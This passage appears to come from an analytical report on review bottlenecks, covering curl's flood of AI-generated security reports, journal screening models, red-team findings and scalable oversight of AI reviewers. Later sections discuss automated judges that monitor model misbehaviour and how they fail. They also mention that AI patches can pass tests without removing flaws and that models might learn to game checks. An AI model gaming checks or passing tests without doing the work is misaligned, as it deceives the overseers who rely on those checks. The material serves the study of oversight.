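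To estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, an auditor should sample each group in proportion to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. At the rates found here, about 10% of the re-reads should go to disputed claims, almost exactly the share in the study.

If rejected claims followed the same pattern, a second checker would dispute about 3,150 of the 86,000 rejections. About 5% of those disputed claims would be genuine, the same base rate as in the original queue. An auditor would then need about 20 re-reads, instead of 172, to find a genuine claim that had been rejected.

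Agreement between checkers is weaker evidence when they are likely to make the same mistakes. In the cardiology study, both models received the same guideline passages, so both could accept a wrong claim if the search had not retrieved the passage that contradicted it. The model used as the second judge had also written the answers, and may have repeated its own errors when judging them.

### Delay as the queue nears capacity

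The cost per finding doesn't measure how long a genuine report waits for review. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) defines "verification pressure" as the rate at which claims arrive, multiplied by the effort needed to check one and divided by the reviewers' capacity. When this pressure is above 1, reviewers cannot check everything. Long delays begin even below 1, because claims arrive irregularly and reviewers can't use a quiet week to check claims that haven't arrived yet.

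In the simplest queueing model, claims arrive at random at an average rate M, and a single reviewer can handle μ of them per week on average, with review times that also vary at random. The average time from arrival to verdict is

T = 1 / (μ − M)

Suppose a team can handle ten reports a week and receives one genuine report every two weeks. The rest are false, so the base rate falls as volume rises.

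| Reports per week | Base rate | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1.4 days |
| 8 | 6.3% | 3.5 days |
| 9 | 5.6% | 1 week |
| 9.5 | 5.3% | 2 weeks |
| 9.9 | 5.1% | 10 weeks |

Between the last two rows, the cost per finding rises by 4% while the delay grows fivefold. Genuine reports wait as long as false ones, and users run the flawed software in the meantime. At ten reports a week, the backlog grows without limit. The pre-screen from the earlier example would cut 9.9 reports a week to about 1.4 and the wait to less than a day. It would also discard one genuine report in ten.

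Curl seems to have been near this limit in May 2026. At the 2025 review times, seven reports a week would take 10 to 84 person-hours. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and that the backlog would grow unless the team handled them about as fast as they arrived.

Reports can also arrive in bigger bursts than the model assumes. *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* records 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as curl had received over two months two years earlier. The team had assessed most of them by the following Monday, and Stenberg wanted to avoid falling behind because nobody knew when the next such day would come. He entered the 45 findings from OSS-Scanner's email into curl's issue tracker over several days to soften the impact, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Spreading out a burst gives reviewers time for other reports in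 between, though the total work stays the same.

A team can also keep up by spending less time on each claim. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that if researchers produce k times as many papers and review capacity stays the same, the time available for each paper falls to roughly 1/k of what it was. Shorter reviews keep the queue short, but reviewers will miss more genuine claims if these take several attempts to confirm.

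Stenberg (2026) described how curl's maintainers used the July pause to return to features and code they had neglected. Reviewing had led to that neglect, which person-hours alone don't measure. Stenberg also expected a rush of delayed reports in August, with more duplicates than usual. A pause gives reviewers a rest but delays fixes for any flaws people find during it.

### Journals and cheap papers

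Academic journals have a similar problem now that AI makes papers cheap to write. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model a journal that receives genuine contributions, papers with technical flaws, and papers that are valid but too minor to matter. An AI screen instantly removes a share δ of the flawed papers and never rejects a sound one. It also passes all the minor papers, since nothing in them is wrong. Human reviewers have a fixed amount of time, judge only significance and find no further technical flaws. If the three kinds arrive at rates G, F and V, the reviewers' load is

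M = G + (1 − δ) × F + V

and the delay is again 1 / (μ − M).

Curl's OSS-Scanner batch had the same three parts: five vulnerabilities, four wrong claims and 36 real bugs with no security impact. A perfect check for technical errors would have cut the 45 claims to 41, and a perfect filter for significance would have cut them to nine. In the model, V/F determines which filter saves more reviewer time for the same improvement in detection, after adjusting for how many submitters each filter deters. Here V/F is 36/4, or 9. But judging significance may be harder to automate, since curl's own team has reversed a verdict on it within hours.

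Authors in the model can also go elsewhere. Longer delays drive away some genuine authors, starting with the least capable, who gain least from publishing in the journal. The average quality of the genuine papers it receives therefore rises while total research output falls, so an editor who watched only average quality would think things were improving.

A second feedback works through precision. Reviewers accept some poor papers, which makes acceptance worth less to genuine authors. Some of them leave, which lowers precision again. Bichler and Gopal give a numerical example in which up to 1 unit of genuine papers could arrive per period and reviewers can handle 1.5 units in total:

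| Poor papers that reach reviewers | Genuine papers submitted | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.97 | 91% |
| 0.40 | 0.73 | 65% |
| 0.68 | 0.29 | 30% |
| slightly more | 0 | 0% |

At the last step, all the remaining genuine authors leave at once. Removing the extra poor papers would not bring them back, because nobody wants to submit to a journal whose acceptances mean nothing.

In the model, a journal can collapse like this whenever its reviewers accept some poor papers. The numerical example pessimistically assumes that they accept poor papers as often as genuine ones. If they accepted none, junk could still cause delay but not this loss of credibility. Curl's genuine reports did not disappear when its base rate fell to 5% in 2025. Its maintainers were accepting few false claims, and someone who finds a flaw in curl can't take it to a rival project. Bichler and Gopal also keep reviewers'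 error rates fixed when they derive the collapse. Reviewers who became stricter as genuine papers became rarer would protect the journal's precision but reject more good work. The model is theoretical, and the paper's conference data do not test it.

In an extension, the significance filter wrongly removes some genuine papers. Delay still falls, but precision improves only if the filter removes a larger share of the poor papers that reviewers would have accepted than of the genuine ones. Bichler and Gopal therefore recommend that journals set a minimum share of genuine papers that the filter must keep, and that they audit both kinds of screening error.

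Review capacity may also shrink as the quality of the queue falls. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models reviewers who give more time when they expect it to establish more knowledge. As papers become easier to produce, editors find it harder to tell strong work from weak. Past a certain point, more attention goes to weak papers and reviewers may withdraw, even if the editor makes the best possible choices. In the model, easier production would not reduce capacity if editors could see quality directly.

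Achim cites industry figures showing that researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so the number accepted did not fall. On these figures, editors must ask more people to get each review, but total reviewing capacity has not necessarily shrunk.

Some proposals try to limit submissions or make review capacity grow with them. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) reports that *California Management Review* introduced submission fees in September 2026 after its caps on submissions proved insufficient. The paper analyses quotas, which push authors to send only their best work without requiring the journal to judge quality first. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes that each submission name one of its authors as a reviewer, with an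 optional AI check to turn back papers that are not ready. Stenberg considered a refundable fee for curl in 2025. He thought it would probably slow submissions significantly, but found it rather hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone.

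## How should red-team findings be triaged when most are false?

A team should run the cheapest checks first, rank the remaining claims by expected value per hour of review, and reserve some time for claims that are unlikely to be true but would be serious if they were. Findings now cost far less to produce than to check. In slides from October 2026, Stenberg quotes an example from the firm Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. At half an hour each, the labour to review them came to $128,000, or about $36 per finding.

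### What each stage removes and what it can lose

Triage and its aftermath have five stages: removing duplicates, reproducing the flaw, judging its severity, human confirmation and repair.

Removing duplicates first saves a team from testing the same flaw twice. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, or 23%. Anthropic uses this label only for repeats of its own findings, so better sorting could in principle have caught them before any maintainer saw them. VulnCheck takes the recent jump in duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, which this label does not cover.

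At this stage, reviewers risk closing a report of a new flaw because it resembles an old one. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) describes researchers who give each newly announced curl flaw and its fix to AI models, which then look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fix. Some of the resulting reports will look like duplicates but describe something the fix missed. Reviewers can quickly check for this by running the new report's test on the repaired code.

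Automatic reproduction, which runs the submitted proof of concept on a separate copy of the software, removes invented flaws. Brockmeier (2026) describes one such flaw in *Open source security in spite of AI*. In May 2025, curl received a report about its handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol. The report included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, but the function it blamed did not exist and the debugger output was fake. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wasted a lot of time on the report, although trying to run the code would have exposed the problem.

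Requiring a working reproducer now adds little work for honest reporters. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that building one used to be really complicated and now takes "a prompt or two". But a reproducer doesn't show that the behavior it triggers matters. OSS-Scanner supplied reproducers with its 45 findings, and curl's maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities.

Automatic reproduction tests can miss genuine flaws that appear only under particular conditions. According to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, the high-severity flaw reported to curl in September 2026 required an upload of about 135 kilobytes and a particular sequence of memory allocations, which differs between versions of Linux. Even then, the most likely result was a crash. An automatic test on the wrong system might have missed the flaw. The reporter avoided this problem by packaging a complete environment in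 which the attack worked. When a test fails to reproduce a potentially severe flaw, the claim should go to a person or a second test environment instead of being closed.

Judging severity removes claims that are true but fall below the project's standard. Three of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from the Mythos scan of curl were shortcomings that the documentation already described. curl's disclosure policy gives examples of problems that don't count as vulnerabilities, and a scanner could use such a list to drop claims before anyone sends them. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings rated high or critical by May 2026. They judged 1,587 to be real but only 1,094 to be that severe, so 493 were real but overrated, about three times the 165 that were false.

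A reviewer can also underrate a flaw, because she doesn't know how everyone uses the software. *A CVE dispute* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a bug that could make curl accept the wrong security certificate for a web address beginning with a dot. Curl's team fixed it in December 2025 but thought an attack was too unlikely for the bug to deserve an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which sided with curl more than four months later, in June 2026. If the team had been wrong, new versions of curl would still have been safe, but nobody would have warned people using old ones.

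Human confirmation catches claims whose code runs correctly but whose conclusion is wrong. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's team members test the code and question the reporter. A reviewer who has become too strict, or who gives up after one failed attempt to confirm a finding, will reject genuine findings at this stage.

Curl now lets outsiders check some of these verdicts. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains that minor reports carry a public label while the team assesses them, and that anyone with a convincing argument can get a verdict reconsidered. A weakness of the new system is that a maintainer has to notice that a report describes a possible vulnerability before she can label it, and reporters often don't mention security in the title.

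### Ranking claims by value per hour

After the cheap checks, a team with more claims than time can rank them by

score = p × v / t

where p is the probability that a claim is genuine, v is the value of finding out if it is, and t is the review time in hours. The score is the value that the team can expect from an hour spent on that claim. Working down the list from the highest score gets the most expected value out of a fixed number of hours, apart from small losses when the last claim doesn't fit.

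| | Probability genuine | Value if genuine | Review time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe claim | 2% | 100 | 1 hour | 2 |
| Minor claim | 30% | 5 | half an hour | 3 |

Suppose a team has eight hours a day for review and receives 20 minor claims and four severe ones each day. The minor claims alone would take ten hours and always rank higher, so the team never opens a severe one. Over 250 working days, 1,000 severe claims arrive and about 20 of them are genuine. The team misses all 20, even if its reviewers make no mistakes on the claims they open.

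If the team reserves two hours a day for severe claims, it finds about ten of the 20 but gives up about 300 minor findings. By the values in the table, the ten severe findings are worth 1,000 and the 300 minor ones are worth 1,500, so the reserve lowers the total from 6,000 to 5,500, or by 8%.

The team should accept this loss because p and v are guesses. The severe claims would rank first if more than 3% of them were genuine, and a team that never reviews one can't find out whether that is so. With the reserve, the team reviews 500 severe claims a year and should find about 10 genuine ones if the true rate is 2%, or 25 if it is 5%. It should choose these 500 at random from all the severe claims so that the results apply to the whole group.

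Past verdicts can also make p too low. If reviewers have missed half of the genuine severe claims because they are rare, a recorded rate of 2% means the true rate is 4%. A reviewer who missed none would get a score of 4 from the same claims.

The value v shouldn't come from the reporter's label. Curl used to pay $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and according to Brockmeier, Stenberg believes this is why reporters labeled every flaw critical. Ranking by such labels would reward exaggeration with a faster review. AI ratings need discounting too. Based on the May figures, if a truly severe flaw is worth 100 and an overrated one is worth 5, a finding that Claude rated high or critical is worth about 64 on average.

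A quick first check can reverse the ranking of severe and minor claims. Suppose a six-minute test passes 90% of genuine claims and 10% of false ones, and the team fully reviews only the claims that pass. For 100 severe claims, testing takes 10 hours, review takes 11.6 hours, and the team finds 1.8 genuine flaws. This raises the score from 2 to 8.3. For 100 minor claims, the same test raises the score only from 3 to 5. The severe claims gain more because, without the test, reviewers spend almost all of their time on false ones.

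### Curl's rule changes as natural experiments

Curl's team has tried many ways to manage the flow of reports. Most of their effects are uncertain because none was tested against a control group and AI models improved over the same period.

| Change | What followed | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Asking reporters to declare AI use | Worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it | None on volume or base rate |
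| Banning people who used AI | They could open a new account the next day | Little |
| Public shaming | Some improvement, but the bad reports continued | Perhaps a slightly lower volume |
| Ending payments, 1 February 2026 | Fewer reports at first, then about double the 2025 rate by April | No lasting cut in volume, unclear for the base rate |
| Returning to HackerOne, 1 March 2026 | Volume and base rate both rose | Perhaps a higher volume |
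| Filing low- and medium-severity reports in public, 26 October 2026 | More than 50 public reports by 14 November | More people able to help, unclear for volume |
| Raising the bar for "low" | Some former vulnerabilities now count as bugs | A stricter standard and a lower measured base rate |

Asking reporters whether they had used AI probably failed because those who admitted it could expect suspicion, or even a ban. At Wordfence, which pays the same either way, about two-thirds of reporters said they had used it.

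When curl stopped paying for reports, it also moved them from HackerOne to GitHub. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending payments might not make much difference. By the time curl announced its return to HackerOne, he thought the number of reports had fallen substantially, but he suspected that the move to GitHub was partly responsible. Reports later surged on HackerOne even though curl was still not paying for them, so ending payments did not keep volume down for long.

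Nobody can separate its effect on the base rate from that of better models, which arrived in the same months. Projects that don't pay for reports can also be flooded with them. After Stenberg's conference talk in February, an audience member described a 600% increase in security reports at a project that had never offered a bounty.

Reports to curl seem to have fallen after it switched to public filing. In the week before the switch, curl received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* counts more than 50 public reports since then, or roughly three a day, and that total may include the 45 from OSS-Scanner. This is weak evidence that the rule reduced volume, because the team adopted it in response to an exceptionally bad week, which is usually followed by a better one anyway.

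Stenberg hoped that more people would share the work of handling reports, though he did not expect each report to take less work. He accepted that attackers would learn of minor flaws slightly earlier. The rule may help severe claims most. Only reports of high or critical severity now belong in the private HackerOne queue, and over 90% of past submissions fell below that level. Minor claims can therefore no longer bury a severe one, which has a similar effect to reserving review time. This depends on reporters choosing the right queue. Stenberg considers it "basically unheard of" for them to understate a problem, and anyone in doubt can still report privately.

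Raising the bar for "low" could greatly change the measured base rate of a small batch. If two of OSS-Scanner's 36 ordinary bugs would have passed under the old standard, the confirmed share would have been 16% instead of 11%, about the same as in curl's general queue. The team could measure the effect by rejudging a sample of old reports under the new standard.

Stenberg's team considered dismissing all low-severity reports but decided against it because a reporter can appeal, and another organisation would then give a real vulnerability a CVE number anyway.

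### Genuine findings that wait for repair

By November 2026, Anthropic's ledger marked 217 findings as fixed, only 15 more than in September, while the company's AI had produced almost 12,000 new candidates. VulnCheck treats this as a failure of the programme. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the 217 include only entries with the status "fixed", whereas Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 findings that maintainers have patched. According to Garrity, the dashboard's figure was 421 in September, so maintainers had patched about 208 in two months.

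Even at the pace implied by the higher count, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the 4,458 other findings that Anthropic has reported to them, though some of those findings don't need a patch. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes 5,276 ledger entries as validated, but that number is what remains after subtracting duplicates and withdrawn entries, and it includes findings that no outside firm has checked.

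The dashboard shows delays at several points. Of the 6,009 findings that security firms had confirmed, only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many more. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 (71%) of the 5,087 reports they received by either route, but had patched only 12%, so most of the wait seems to come after the first reply. The totals don't distinguish unpatched findings that are waiting for assessment from those that are waiting for repair or that maintainers have rejected. HackerOne's growing backlog of reports already accepted as valid is clearer evidence that repair can be the bottleneck.

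At curl, assessing a reported flaw takes longer than fixing it, and Stenberg notes that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. But many quick fixes together still take time, which may be why some of the OSS-Scanner problems were still unfixed after 13 days.

Anthropic created OSS-Scanner partly to get around its shortage of people to validate findings, which it describes in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Enrolled projects receive reports that no person has checked, so confirming them falls to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Curl joined in a month when its maintainers already felt overloaded.

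Checking findings before sending them may lead to more repairs. KIberblick, which runs a small AI-assisted search, verifies each finding and includes evidence that a maintainer can follow. It reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80%. That is eight findings per project, close to Anthropic's average of 7.5, so a lighter load per project doesn't explain the higher repair rate. But KIberblick chose the projects and reported its own results, and its findings may have been easier to fix.

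AI can write patches too, but a reviewer still has to check them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often covered only some of the vulnerable code, or passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. The results show that a patch can stop the reproducer from working and still leave the software vulnerable. Because all six flaws were difficult, the results don't show how well the models would repair an ordinary bug.

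If the same people review and repair, repair time belongs in the ranking rule. A genuine claim then costs a further r hours, so the score becomes

score = p × v / (t + p × r)

Suppose every repair takes ten hours. The severe claim now scores 2 / (1 + 0.2), or 1.7, while the minor one scores 1.5 / (0.5 + 3), or 0.4. The severe claim ranks first whenever a repair takes more than about 53 minutes, because minor claims are genuine more often and so take more repair time on average. A team that counts only review hours may fill its repair backlog with minor bugs and never review the severe claims.

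### When the finding is about a model's behaviour

Red teams also look for prompts that make AI models misbehave. They often use an automated judge, a second model that reads the transcripts and flags possible misbehaviour for people to confirm. The judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirm, depends heavily on which transcripts it reads.

Suppose a judge flags 90% of transcripts that contain misbehaviour and 1% of those that don't. If a red team's prompts provoke misbehaviour in 10% of transcripts, human reviewers will confirm 91% of the flags. If the same judge monitors ordinary use, where one transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, they will confirm only 8%. A high confirmation rate in a red-team exercise therefore doesn't mean that most flags from a deployed model will be genuine. The confirmation rate also doesn't account for misbehaviour the judge failed to flag.

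Findings are also harder to reproduce, because a model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. If a prompt causes misbehaviour in 2% of runs, ten more runs have only an 18% chance of showing it again. A red team that closed every finding it couldn't reproduce in ten attempts would lose about four-fifths of such findings. It would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once.

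More runs also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Even on a harmless prompt, this judge has about a 78% chance of raising at least one false flag in 149 runs. A person therefore has to read the flagged runs before treating the finding as reproduced. A behaviour that appears in 2% of runs can still be serious, since a prompt that people send a million times would trigger it about 20,000 times.

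## What does this mean for scalable oversight?

AI reviewers can read far more than people can, but somebody still has to confirm what they flag, find out what they miss and make sure that they actually check. If AI output is mostly right, errors are the rare items, and reviewers who expect few errors have little reason to look for them.

### How accurate are AI reviewers?

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and measured how many each of twelve AI systems found. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as contradictions between sections. On the astrophysics papers, the researchers' own system, Skepthical, did best, finding 71% of the errors. It combines several language models with software that checks equations and arithmetic.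 On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 did best, finding 81% when it had detailed instructions. Stronger models have come out since.

The researchers also ran each system on copies without planted errors and counted how many of its flags were clearly false. For most systems, fewer than 10% of flags were clearly false. Mathematics flags were the exception. Across the stronger systems, 30% of those on astrophysics papers and 67% of those on machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues.

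Zubeldia and colleagues call this share the "false-positive rate", but it is one minus precision, so it depends on how many real problems the papers contained. A false acceptance rate would divide the false flags by all the sound statements a system could have flagged, and nobody counted those statements.

The "clean" papers were ordinary preprints with whatever mistakes their authors had made, so a flag on one of them could be right. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and three were clearly false. If the other 103 were all real problems, about 3% of the flags were false. If the papers had contained a tenth as many real problems and Skepthical had raised the same three false flags, that share would have been about 23%, and if the papers had been perfect, it would have been 100%.

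The gap in mathematics between the two fields could have the same cause. If the systems raised the same number of false flags in both fields, about a fifth as many real mathematical errors in the machine-learning papers would be enough to explain the gap. Those papers had fewer equations (a median of 5, compared with 12 in the other field), but fewer equations should also lead to fewer false flags.

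Software, not people, decided which flags were false. Python code checked the flags about numbers, and panels of AI models judged those about citations and general issues. Skepthical's own mathematics checker judged the mathematics flags of every system. In the astrophysics papers, that checker had identified only 7 of the 31 planted mathematics errors that Skepthical's full reviews found, so it may have called some valid objections false. The judges of general issues agreed only weakly (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58). They agreed much better on whether a review had found a planted error, and a human who checked one paper agreed with them in 127 of 132 cases.

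Instructions affected both detection and false flags. A 471-word prompt that named the kinds of error to look for raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate on astrophysics papers from 37% to 53%, but the share of its flags that were false rose from 1% to 19%. The model seems to have applied a more lenient criterion. With a much longer prompt that also explained how to check for each kind of error, the detection rate was the same but 5% of its flags were false, so the model seems to have become better at distinguishing real errors from false ones. But on the machine-learning papers, the longer prompt did not reduce the share of flags that were false.

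Earlier AI reviewers faced a similar trade-off. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors rated AI critiques of code on whether they caught a known bug and whether they included invented bugs or nitpicks. A model could usually improve its score for catching bugs by writing a longer critique that covered more points.

A second AI reviewer can help because different systems miss different errors. Skepthical found 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, and the coding agent Claude Code found 91%. Their results overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance, so together they should find about 98%. A person would then have two sets of flags to confirm.

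At OpenAI, an AI model reviews every proposed code change. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI systems now produce more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that over 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews were positive. This figure is closer to a measure of precision than of missed problems, because developers can't react to comments the reviewer never made. The same model also writes code, so it may overlook its own mistakes when it reviews that code.

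### Paying people to find rare errors

Someone who checks the work of a dependable AI system should accept nearly all of it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that keeping such a reviewer alert becomes more expensive as the AI improves. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, this is because people need more pay to keep putting effort into reviewing output that is almost always correct.

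Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a more general version of the argument. Suppose that an AI system's answer is wrong with probability p. A worker who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, corrects a wrong answer with probability q(e), and the effort costs her c(e). The final answer is then right with probability

1 − p × (1 − q(e))

If her employer pays R for each right answer, her effort adds R × p × q(e) to her expected pay. When p is small, she earns almost as much by accepting whatever the AI produces.

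In the simplest example, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. The worker does best by choosing e = R × p, so an employer who wants an effort of 0.8 must pay 0.8/p for each right answer. That effort costs the worker 0.32.

| AI error rate | Pay needed per right answer | Pay as a multiple of the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 25 |
| 1% | 80 | 250 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 2,500 |

Yin and colleagues prove that pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p under any scheme that is linear in the number of right answers, including one that pays only for a random sample of checked answers. More elaborate schemes based on accuracy might cost less, but the required pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

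These results assume that workers care only about pay and effort, and that an employer can't fine them for mistakes. Many reviewers have other reasons to be careful. A radiologist may worry about her patients or a lawsuit, and some open-source maintainers are unpaid. The argument is therefore most convincing for paid labelling work, where people have little stake in the result.

Yin and colleagues propose a form of seeding as the remedy. In a small share of tasks, the employer deliberately shows a wrong AI answer and pays a bonus to a worker who corrects it. Workers can't identify these tasks without checking the answer, so they have a reason to check every answer. In the example, seeding 5% of tasks with a bonus of 16 produces an effort of 0.8 whatever the AI's error rate. The bonuses cost an average of 0.64 per task, twice the cost of the effort. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only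 on simulated workers.

Bastani and Cachon suggest that companies may instead delay adopting better AI, stop reviewing its output and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The last idea appeared earlier in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), which modelled how an organisation weighs an AI's decisions against the need to motivate people. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes a "sweet spot" where AI makes bad decisions often enough to keep people involved. Seeding errors seems better than choosing a less reliable system, because the employer knows where they are and can remove them before anyone uses the output.

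Another option is to show people only the cases where errors are likely. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) found that the best policy let AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent uncertain ones to people. Like a pre-screen, this makes rare items a larger share of what reviewers see, but it also means that nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes.

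### Research that increases confidence in wrong answers

People may fail to find errors even when they look. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to assess answers from GPT-4, a much older model, to 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%. They read its answer, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and then gave a final probability. Half also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

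Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right and those without it got 74%, which was not a significant difference. After about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had always agreed with the AI, which would have scored 75%.

On average, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did learn something. But people who weighed the evidence correctly should, on average, have become less confident in the wrong answers. Several wrote that they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing is a reason for more trust only if their research would probably have exposed a mistake. When the AI was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead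 a non-expert towards the right answer.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people used an older chatbot to answer similar questions. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could question it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the chatbot alone.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged fewer messages with the model were right more often. This could mean that they answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. This strategy raises the score if people know some things that the model doesn't, but it can't catch the model's errors on questions people can't answer themselves.

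These experiments tested simple forms of oversight, mostly with non-experts, and Recchia and colleagues caution that stronger methods might do better. In the main study, a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong, and the researchers did not vary this rate. The results show that people can fail to use evidence well, but not that they use it less well when errors are rare.

### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

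The experiment with AI-written financial summaries in *Counting the Bandages* also tested what happens when an AI reviewer has false information about the error rate. As before, checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of summaries contained an error.

In this part of the experiment, 12 of the 40 summaries (30%) contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told the true rate, it caught every error. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per summary and missed an error in 9 of the 12 summaries that had one (75%).

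The reviewer missed these errors because it didn't look up the lines that would have exposed them. Whenever it did look up such a line, it corrected the figure. This resembles a lower quitting threshold (ending the search sooner) more than a stricter criterion (needing more evidence to call something an error). Skipping the check was sensible given the information the reviewer had, because 3% is below the break-even rate. But going by the times in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per summary and caused 135 minutes of later work.

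Even when warned to treat the stated rate as unverified, the reviewer still let errors through in 17.5% of summaries. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing.

The experiment was small and used a single Claude model, with planted errors and explicit costs. It did not test people, who might follow a stated error rate less literally. It is still a reason to make important checks compulsory instead of leaving them to the reviewer. The peer-review benchmark provides some support for this. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical, which has to retrieve the cited papers, found 47% of citation errors, while Claude Code, which could have retrieved them but never did, found 27%. Skepthical had no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew that literature.

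Small differences near the break-even rate can also have large effects. When the AI reviewer knew the true error rate, it nearly always checked either all nine figures or none. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a model that predicts similar jumps for human workers, whose behaviour can differ sharply because of tiny differences in their ability to verify AI output.

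An organisation therefore needs good evidence about the error rate before it lets reviewers check less. By the rule of three, reviewers need to fully check about 67 summaries without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5%. In another of the paper's examples, checking is worthwhile down to an error rate of 0.85%, and showing that the rate is below that takes 352 summaries. Underestimating the error rate can also be worse than overestimating it. In the paper's model, if the true rate is more than ten times the break-even rate, underestimating it tenfold leads to almost five times the loss from overestimating it tenfold.

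### What a machine check leaves to people

For some claims, a mechanical check can replace much of the reviewer's judgement. A proof assistant is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, barring a fault in the program. Its false acceptance rate is close to zero, so almost every proof it accepts is valid even when valid ones are extremely rare. It also applies the same standard whatever the base rate.

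People still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts lists, with a proof that it works, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A reader can notice this omission without following the proof, which may be far longer than the statement, but she has to understand every definition the statement relies on.

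Checking whether a proof answers the intended question can be most of the work. In the Erdős study, most of the technically correct answers were based on a misreading of the question, so a perfect proof checker would have raised the base rate only from 6.5% to 21%, leaving reviewers with almost four unsuitable answers for each one they wanted. If AI systems become good at stating the right theorem, the problem for reviewers will instead be noticing the occasional wrong one.

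Skepthical's mathematics checker has the same difficulty. Its algebra software can confirm an equation that was miscopied from the paper, so a language model first compares the copy with the original. The model also assesses the paper's starting formulas, because every later step can be correct even if the starting formula is wrong. Most of the numerical errors that the automatic check missed were in statements the system had never selected for checking.

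A runnable demonstration establishes less than a proof does. If a bug report includes an input that crashes the program, the reviewer doesn't have to judge whether the report sounds convincing, but she still has to judge whether the crash matters, as curl's maintainers did with OSS-Scanner's findings.

Tests can't show that a program has no errors, because they cover only some of its possible inputs. *Aletheia* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check code (not the mathematics agent of the same name), notes that automatically written tests often have poor coverage. It is also hard to specify what such tests should require for open-ended tasks. Trębacz warns that models might learn to game the checks.

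### From verdicts to training labels

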